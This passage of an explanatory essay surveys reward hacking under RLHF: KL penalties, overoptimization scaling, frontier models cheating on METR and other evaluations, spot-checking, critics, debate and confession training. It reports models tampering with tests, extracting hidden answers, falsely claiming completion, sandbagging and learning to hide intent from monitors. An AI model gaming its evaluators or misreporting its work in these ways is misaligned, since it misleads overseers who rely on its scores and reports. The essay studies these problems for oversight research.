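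She points out that the robot hand learned everything by reinforcement, so it had no concept of grasping before the raters' approval shaped its behaviour. A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and RLHF then adjusts a policy that can already do much of what people ask. She thinks such a model mostly reasons the way people do in its training text, and doesn't reason about the people who will rate it.

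Pretraining can supply both kinds of knowledge when a false belief is widespread. The model may have learned the truth from specialists' papers and the popular belief from everything else. If the raters share the popular belief, they reward the model for repeating it, even if the model has also learned the truth. The model can exploit this blind spot without modelling its raters, because repeating what most people say is a simple habit.

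A third commenter objected that it is meaningless to say that pretraining makes exploitation easier without saying how much easier. Pretraining makes honest work easier too, and systems trained with RLHF don't always exploit their users. The objection is fair, but a pessimist would reply that the exploits that matter are the ones nobody has noticed, so it is only weak evidence against exploitation that systems seem to work.

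### How far a policy moves from its starting point

The optimist also relies on the penalty in RLHF for moving away from the starting policy, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes as typical. Developers measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this reward for a summary y of a post x:

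R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty encourages varied outputs and stops the policy from writing summaries very unlike those the reward model has learned to judge.

The KL penalty depends on how unusual an output is, not on how harmful it is. If a policy switches entirely to a kind of answer that the starting policy gives with probability p, the KL divergence is at least −ln p. This minimum is about 13.8 for bribes that the starting policy offers once in a million answers, and about 0.7 for long answers that it gives half the time. The penalty therefore discourages rare exploits but does little to stop a policy from using common ones more often.

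Stiennon and colleagues varied β to train policies that were optimised to different degrees against their reward model, then asked people to compare the policies' summaries with those written by the original posters. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less and less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. The most heavily optimised samples included tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

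This is good evidence that staying close to a pretrained policy limits the damage from a flawed reward model. It is weaker evidence about flawed raters because, as Wentworth's character points out, the experiment also used human ratings to judge the summaries. People are unlikely to reward "pls halp", so that exploit probably came from a blind spot in the reward model that people could easily see. If a policy near the starting point had learned to write summaries that were wrong in ways readers didn't check, the raters would have counted it as a success.

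In their main experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that people also preferred summaries from a policy with 6.7 billion parameters to those from one with 1.3 billion. But they trained each policy with a reward model of the same size, so the evaluator improved too. Measuring the effect of a stronger policy alone requires keeping the evaluator fixed.

### Larger policies under a fixed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small networks in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, diabetes treatment and the video game Riverraid. They defined a true reward for each simulation and trained the networks on nine flawed versions. They varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

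| Simulation | Flaw in the training reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there an abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
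| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In the example with average speed, the policy controlled a car that had to join a busy road. Smaller networks merged the car into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it before it reached the road. Suppose that merging leaves 19 cars moving at 20 metres per second and the merging car at 15, for an average of 19.75. If the car stops and the other 19 go at 25, it never reaches its destination, but the average rises to 23.75.

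"Stop the car" is a shorter rule than "merge safely", yet only the larger networks learned it. A rule's length in words therefore doesn't reliably show how hard it is to learn. Exploitation can also increase with capability even when the networks have no model of the evaluator, since the evaluator here was a fixed formula and the networks received information only about cars.

The abrupt changes are worrying because a developer who tested a series of small networks would have had little warning about the next one. But a flawed reward did not always lead to exploitation. In the Riverraid version with a penalty for shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and also earned more true points. Training time mattered as well as network size. When the training reward put too little weight on smooth movement, true reward at first rose with it, then fell as Pan and colleagues trained a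 network for longer.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that policy size had a much weaker effect in language models. They used a large reward model as the ground truth, which was cheaper than collecting human judgements. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on the results. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the large one to measure how good the answers really were.

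With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the results, and this β has nothing to do with the strength of the penalty. The reward rises, peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. For larger reward models, β was smaller while α hardly changed, so policies could improve for longer before getting worse. With α = 1, for example, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

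Making the policy larger had no such effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But the distance at which the true reward peaked and the gap between the training score and the true reward were almost the same for both. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner.

They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the true reward at any given distance and only made the policy stop moving earlier. If that holds generally, the penalty protects against exploitation only by limiting how much training changes the policy, which also limits how much the policy can improve at the task. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

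The optimist in Davis's dialogue cites this study as evidence that policy size basically doesn't matter. The evidence is weak, because the study compared only two policies, whose sizes differ by a factor of five, while Pan and colleagues compared networks over a far wider range. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be capable of actively manipulating an evaluator, and they warn that the trends may break down once models are. Their labels also came from a network, so the experiment left out human errors.

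A later experiment with more model sizes had mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained against language models acting as judges. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher "true quality", again as measured by another trained model. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the largest policy still reached the highest peak, but its quality began to decline after about 130 training steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded training. The largest policy seems to have found the judge's weaknesses sooner because it was stronger, although the paper cautions that the curves don't identify a mechanism.

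None of these results requires the policy to predict its evaluator. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fitted a new formula to experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as ground truth, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They compare optimising a reward to using unreliable comparisons to choose among random numbers from a bell curve, where the numbers contain no information about the comparer. Simple habits also seem to matter more in weaker models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

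A developer could try to keep up by making the evaluator larger too. That worked for Gao and colleagues, who trained all their reward models the same way. But when the training differs, size is a poor guide to how well an evaluator resists exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers in which one answer exploited a typical weakness. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of exploit than others with 3 and 8 billion.

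### Do newer models cheat more?

Frontier models are far more capable than the ones in these experiments, and they do exploit their tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with testing AI models, lists cases in which frontier models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, took advantage of visible tests, reused stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their programs. It is much harder to say whether the rate has risen with each generation. The survey does not infer a general effect of scale from differences between models, because the rates depend on whether a model could inspect the tests, how many times it ran and what the researchers counted as an exploit.

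Comparisons between closely related models suggest that training strongly affects how often a model exploits its evaluator. The survey cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. Such training can make a model both better at the task and more likely to exploit its evaluator.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) tried to separate the ability to exploit an evaluator from the tendency to do so. It questioned models about an evaluator to test how well they could model it, and measured how often they exploited it. In one environment, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.62 for evaluator modelling and 0.48 for exploitation, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.78 and 0.65. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions also raised their evaluator-modelling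 scores, from 0.65 to 0.82 for Llama 3. But the study reports that safety behaviour can partly keep a model from using its understanding of an evaluator to exploit it. Modelling an evaluator may therefore become easier as models grow, without every model using that ability.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. R&D World reported that OpenAI had acknowledged instances of the model cheating on tasks and inventing research results.

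The model's 50% time horizon is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate of it depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
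| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The first may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated. The last credits the model with work it didn't do. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) argues more generally that if models can exploit the evaluator, their scores can diverge from their real competence as they improve.

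Some of the model's exploits did not require it to predict the evaluator. In one task, it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests, and in another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. An agent with access to a computer may be able to read how the evaluator works, at least when the evaluator is a program, and this makes a tailored exploit much easier to devise. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as quoted in SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July seemed to be trying mainly to understand how a scorer worked.

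These cases show that a very capable model may still prefer exploitation, but they don't show that capability is the cause. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the model's score of 11.3 hours is roughly on par with that of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from a different company. If METR tested both the same way, two models with similar scores for honest work differed in how often METR caught them cheating. The comparison isn't exact, because cheating lowers the score under METR's usual method. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it.

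Better training can presumably reduce cheating too, but the detected rate can also fall because monitors miss more cases. Suppose one model cheats in 20% of runs and monitors catch 90% of the cases, so the detected rate is 18%. If its successor cheats in 30% of runs and monitors catch 40% of the cases, the detected rate falls to 12%. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

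### Errors that survive review

A policy's mistakes can become harder to find even if it isn't evading anyone on purpose. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI agents that do AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They are concerned about a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe, and they assume that the agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

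Parts of this research have no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors in judging them. One example is deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about real-world behaviour. If developers train agents on people's approval of such work, the surviving mistakes will be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to find them. Human researchers also want reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises agents for it much more strongly.

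When training concentrates the remaining mistakes where reviewers miss them, the number that get through can rise or fall. Suppose a paper has ten mistakes before training and reviewers catch eight, so two remain. If training leaves four mistakes and reviewers catch one, three remain, so the reviewed paper is less accurate than before even though the first draft is more accurate. If training leaves only two mistakes, the reviewed paper is no worse than before, even if reviewers miss both. The outcome depends on how much of the agents' growing skill goes into avoiding all mistakes and how much into avoiding visible ones.

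Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect trouble as agents improve. Agents may make mistakes that people wouldn't, such as choosing a file name that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested. They may rely on arguments that no person can follow. They can also produce far more papers than people can review carefully. In most fields, later experiments would expose many of the mistakes, but a false claim about AI safety may not be exposed until a dangerous system is released.

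For current models, Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence from coding tasks that are impossible to complete, which is an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. If the score depends only on passing, even a highly skilled model can't score well on such tasks through honest work, so these figures don't show which policy is simpler when a model is able to do the task. They are more informative about what models may do when developers give them tasks beyond their ability. Bowkis and colleagues say that many of these errors are still relatively easy to catch, but they expect that to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

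## Can training be arranged so that honest work is the cheaper option?

Developers often can't make a task easier, but they can change how much reward an exploit earns. They can check more of the work, use a second AI system to look for defects, or reward a model for admitting them.

### Random thorough checks

Suppose a policy can either do a task honestly or submit a fake that the usual evaluator always accepts. The developer also gives some answers, chosen at random, a thorough check, such as a full test suite in place of two simple tests. An undetected fake scores 1 and a detected one scores −1. Honest work scores 1 with probability h and otherwise 0. If the developer detects a share a of the fakes, a fake scores on average

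(1 − a) × 1 + a × (−1) = 1 − 2a.

Faking has a higher expected reward than honest work when 1 − 2a is greater than h, where a is the detection rate and h is the rate at which honest work succeeds. To prevent this, the detection rate has to exceed (1 − h)/2, which is 5% for a task where honest work succeeds 90% of the time, 20% where it succeeds 60% of the time and 35% where it succeeds 30% of the time. Harder tasks need more checking because honest work gets less reward on them.

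The rate that matters is the share of fakes detected, not the share of answers checked. If the thorough check finds only half of the fakes, a developer who needs to detect 35% of them has to check 70% of the answers. If the check finds fewer than 35% of them, checking every answer isn't enough. The policy is never penalized for a defect that the thorough check always misses, however often the developer runs it.

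Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tried limited checking on language models with three to four billion parameters. In one of their two tasks, the models wrote programs and could pass by supplying their own test function, which the grader ran. The thorough check was the problem's real test suite. Training ran for 40 steps, starting from a model that already used the exploit in about a quarter of its answers.

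| Passing answers that got a thorough check | Score for a detected exploit | Share of exploits in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53% |
| A third, chosen at random | Penalty | 46–56% |
| A third, from randomly chosen problems | Penalty | 36–52% |
| A third, from the problems with the fewest passing answers | Penalty | Near zero |
| All those from the eight problems with the fewest passing answers | Same as a failure | 46% |
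| All those from the eight problems with the fewest passing answers | Penalty | 0.04% |
| All | Same as a failure | 1–21% |

The penalty was as far below the score for an ordinary failure as a pass was above it, like the −1 in the example. The formula therefore suggests why random checks failed. When a third of fakes are caught, a fake still scores about 0.33 on average, more than honest work scores on any problem the model solves less than a third of the time.

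The targeted checks went to the problems where an undetected exploit gains most. Training again compares answers to the same problem. If passing answers score 1 and failing answers score 0, an exploit that is the only one of 16 answers to pass beats the average by 0.94, but if 14 of the 16 pass, it beats the average by only 0.125. Problems with few passing answers also tend to be hard, and the formula gives the most checking to hard problems. Targeting needed about half as many thorough checks as either random method, because the number of passing answers fell as the exploits disappeared.

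With targeted checks, a budget of 20% was enough to remove the exploit, but 10% was not. Removing the exploit didn't make the models noticeably better at these programming problems. In the other task, an arithmetic puzzle, the model trained with targeted checks had a success rate on new problems 5.3 percentage points higher than the one trained with random checks, though this comparison used only one run of each.

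*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) had more success with random checks, which it combined with a different correction to the training updates. Exploits became rarer even when only a quarter of accepted answers were checked. The model had half a billion parameters and the task was replacing digits according to rules, so the result may not carry over to harder tasks.

### Can a bigger penalty replace checking?

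In theory, a developer can do less checking by punishing detected fakes more severely. If a detected fake scores −F, the detection rate has to exceed (1 − h)/(1 + F).

| Honest success rate | Detected fake scores 0 | Scores −1 | Scores −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 60% | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| 30% | 70% | 35% | 7% |

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether rare, large penalties work as well as frequent, small ones. They trained a small language model against a flawed reward model. Sometimes they replaced the flawed model's score with a better model's score, minus a penalty for any part of the original score that the better model didn't support. They varied how often this happened but kept the frequency times the size of the penalty constant. If only the average penalty mattered, all versions should have worked equally well.

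Frequent checks with a mild penalty improved the model's answers more than rare checks with a severe one. When training included no checks, AI judges that had played no part in it preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66.6% of the time. Checking 2% of answers with a severe penalty raised this only to 67.2%, while checking 20% with a mild penalty raised it to 71.4%. Wang, Du and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. With rare checks, a few heavily penalized answers dominate each training update, so the model gets an erratic signal about what to avoid.

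Larger penalties can also reduce checking if the checker has its own incentives. Suppose every check takes effort and the checker earns a reward for each fake it finds. It will check only if fakes are common enough to justify the effort. With a higher penalty, less checking is enough to deter the policy, so in equilibrium the checker checks less and the share of fakes stays the same. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this result, known as the paradox of penalties, to pairs of AI systems in which one solves problems and the other audits it. In laboratory experiments with people, offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. A developer can avoid the problem by setting the rate of checking in advance.

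### Critics and debate

Checking an answer thoroughly takes a person a lot of work. An AI critic can cut this work by reading the whole answer and pointing out a suspected defect, so the person has only that to verify. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute counts both critics and debate as methods of scalable oversight, which are meant to reduce judgements that people can't make reliably to ones that they can.

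In the hypothetical report with 40 citations, the rater had a 2% chance of opening each citation at the back, and the policy scored higher on average by leaving a citation unchecked as long as that chance was below 10%. If a critic flags bad citations and the rater opens every flagged one, the critic needs to catch only a little over 8% of the bad citations to raise the chance of discovery above 10%. A critic also makes a tailored exploit more complicated, because the policy has to predict what the critic will miss as well as what the rater will.

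This assumes that the critic is good at finding defects and that the evaluator follows up on them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested both assumptions on programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In some runs, a critic also told the judge whether it agreed with the solution and why.

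The critic clearly helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting a wrong solution matters more for exploitation than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the wrong solution. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also checked much less themselves when a critic was present, and treated its opinion as evidence in itself. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals.

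Elasky and colleagues measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts but didn't train a policy on them. Their results show that a critic can reduce the reward for exploits, but leave open whether a policy would then turn to honest work. The paper also cites earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise and are also better critics. Whether critics keep up therefore depends on which ability grows faster.

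A critic doesn't help if the judge sees the defect and still prefers the worse answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and named the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, a logical fallacy or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgement. Together, these tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that used a trick, and they still chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

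All four tricks are fixed exploits that seem to work even against an opponent, though the opponent in this study could not object to them. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick and left the other side's original speeches unchanged. They also told the models which tricks to use and kept only versions that had swayed at least one AI judge. With training, opponents might learn to point out the tricks, and debaters might find better ones.

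Older evidence for such protocols may also be too optimistic. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show that simple oversight methods worked. They concluded that the people involved probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Allowing for mistakes in unknown places

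Irving describes debate as a shortcut for a much larger evaluation, in which people would answer every question that bears on a claim. If people are systematically wrong about some of those questions, the full evaluation can give the wrong result, and a perfect shortcut would give the same wrong result.

Hilton and Irving propose a partial remedy in UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). They assume that people answer at most a small share ε of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute her. The protocol then works like this:

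1. Bob picks a set of questions on which he will reject the human answers. The set can contain at most a share ε of all questions.
2. Whenever the debate reaches a question in that set, Bob can replace the human answer with any answer he likes.
3. If Alice can still establish her claim, no set of human errors of that size could have been responsible for the result. If Bob can overturn it, the protocol reports that the matter is uncertain.

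Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. A claim that depends on one human judgement fails because Bob can replace that judgement. A claim that needs a majority of 21 separate judgements survives if all 21 support it, since at least 11 remain. A policy can then no longer succeed by exploiting a single blind spot. It would need to find enough questions that people get wrong to support its claim even after Bob had replaced ten answers.

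Honest work also becomes harder, because a true claim with only one line of support gets the same verdict as a false one, so an honest debater has to find more. One commenter worried that this would rule out almost everything. If Bob picks his set after hearing the claim, and only a tiny share of all possible questions are relevant to it, he can reject all the relevant ones.

The protocol still needs the assumption that people are wrong about no more than a fraction ε of the questions, and whether this holds depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters choose which questions to ask them. If debaters steer towards questions that people get wrong, people could be wrong about half the questions in an actual debate. Developers can observe which questions debaters ask, but they would still have to assume how often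 people get those questions wrong.

It is also unclear how to choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply under the post suggests having larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample of questions. Another option is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. The reply calls this "not amazing", since it sets the safety margin by what is competitive rather than by what is safe.

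Bob's set would also be far too large to write out. Hilton and Irving suggest saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would reject the answer. Random samples could show whether the copy rejects too many answers. But the copy would have to work out much of its strategy before the debate began, and they don't yet know how to avoid that. They report no experiments with the proposal.

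Bowkis and colleagues raise a related concern that existing oversight protocols, including debate, have no good method for combining pieces of evidence that may be wrong for the same reason. In the example, one misconception could affect all 21 judgements. Bob could replace only ten of them, so the false claim would survive.

### Rewarding a model for admitting faults

Critics and debates use another system to find defects, but the model that did the work may already be able to locate them. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for disclosing them. After the model answers, it is instructed to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report covers what the answer was supposed to achieve, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect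 the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can disclose it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why rewarding honest confessions might work even if the reward models for the task and the confession are both easy to fool. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time and an exploit passes 50% of the time. Exploiting then earns more reward on the task. A lie in the confession might also succeed 50% of the time. But a model that cheated can show how it did so, and the reward model can easily verify one specific admission. If honest confessions are accepted more than 50% of the time, they earn more reward than lies.

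OpenAI tested this by training a model against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The task included writing sentences of prescribed lengths. The model learned to put the required number, such as "(12)", after a sentence regardless of its actual length, and the judge missed more and more violations. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet those became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every violation.

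Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way disobeyed instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases on average. The share of violations it failed to confess must be higher, since the 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those without a violation. Most of these failures occurred because the model had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake.

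It is less clear how much of this came from training. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that the model already confessed quite well before training, and they found no deliberate omissions in its earlier reports. Training may have made the reports more thorough without making the model more honest. Barak and colleagues found that after training the model was more likely to say plainly that its misbehaviour had broken an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models.

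The separate reward may matter, because just asking for a report can achieve little. In *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026), a model without special training wrote a structured self-report along with its answer, and the report mirrored the answer.

Confessions make honest reporting easier, but they leave the reward for exploiting the task unchanged. Developers could penalise whatever a model admits to, but then admitting a fault would reduce its reward. *HACKTRACE* (2026) compared two penalties in programming tasks, one based on the model's self-reports and the other on a detector trained on the model's behaviour. Both kept cheating at about 1%, but models trained with the self-report penalty increasingly reported cheating in honest programs. Late in training, honest programs that passed received an average cheating score of 0.37 from the self-reports,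 compared with 0.01 from the detector. This lowered their reward by 0.75 units, so the self-report penalty fell on honest work as well as cheating. Models trained with it passed fewer new problems honestly (16.8% against 21.5%), although this difference could be due to chance.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) tries to keep honesty training from affecting the main model by putting the honest reporter in a small set of extra parameters, which are switched off while the model does its normal work. This protects the model's skills from side effects, but it doesn't reduce what the model gains from exploits.

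Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer the report's questions honestly without mentioning a problem nobody thought to ask about. A confession can't reveal a defect the model hasn't noticed. If the model represents a defect only in terms that people don't have, neither rewarding honesty nor penalizing a reporter's complexity solves the translation problem. The argument that honesty is easier also weakens when an admission is hard to verify, because the reward model may then reward a plausible denial just as often.

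### Do subtler exploits remain?

The main objection to all these methods is that they remove the exploits that are easiest to find. Exploitation may become rarer, but what remains may be harder to detect.

Whether a policy turns to subtler exploits depends on how difficult they are. Suppose checks have removed the advantage of the crude fake, and the policy has a subtle one that no check can detect if it is done well, which happens with probability q. A failed attempt scores 0. The subtle fake then scores higher on average than honest work only if q is greater than h, the probability that honest work succeeds. At q = 0.4, honest work scores higher on a task where it succeeds 60% of the time, and the fake scores higher on one where honest work succeeds 30% of the time. Closing the easy blind spots can therefore lead the same system to do honest work on easier tasks and use subtler exploits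 on harder ones.

Some evidence supports the objection. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot, for example, stopped lying about failed bookings when a filter removed the lies it detected, but it talked users out of booking instead. Li and colleagues expect a thorough check that still has blind spots to push a policy towards exploiting those blind spots. They cite earlier work in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intent.

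Wang, Du and colleagues looked for a similar effect with a method that economists use to study tax evasion. Taxpayers who know the income above which inspections become stricter tend to report incomes just below it. In one version of the experiment, an answer was checked if its scores from two reward models differed by more than a fixed amount. About 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, compared with 0.1% when checks were random. This difference was in the predicted direction but could have been due to chance. The policy also didn't avoid checks overall, as it triggered them on 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%. Random checks have no threshold to stay below, and in this experiment they improved quality by about as much per check as targeted ones.

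The same study supports the earlier point that training spreads an undetected defect only if the defect increases the reward. It used two flawed reward models, neither of which could verify facts. One gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it made up details about nonexistent books, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. The other rewarded signs of diligence, and policies trained against it often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Neither reward model penalised or rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and that habit didn't become more common.

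The success of targeted checks in Li and colleagues' experiments is harder to interpret. The checks nearly eliminated exploits that the real tests could detect, as well as attempts to supply a false test function, including those in otherwise correct programs. But the runs lasted only 40 steps, which may be too short for a policy to discover subtler exploits. One run with a heavy penalty and a 10% budget shows how a short test can mislead. Exploits fell to 2% of answers about halfway through, rose to 10% by the end, and reached 45% within ten steps of resuming training.

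A better test would use an evaluator that is more reliable than the thorough check and never influences training. The AI judges in Wang, Du and colleagues' experiment come close, and they preferred the answers of policies trained with frequent checks. But they agreed with the better reward model used for those checks on about 86% of comparisons, so they may share some of its blind spots. Experimenters could avoid this problem by using a programming task with planted flaws that they can detect but the thorough check misses. They could then count both kinds of exploit as they checked more often.
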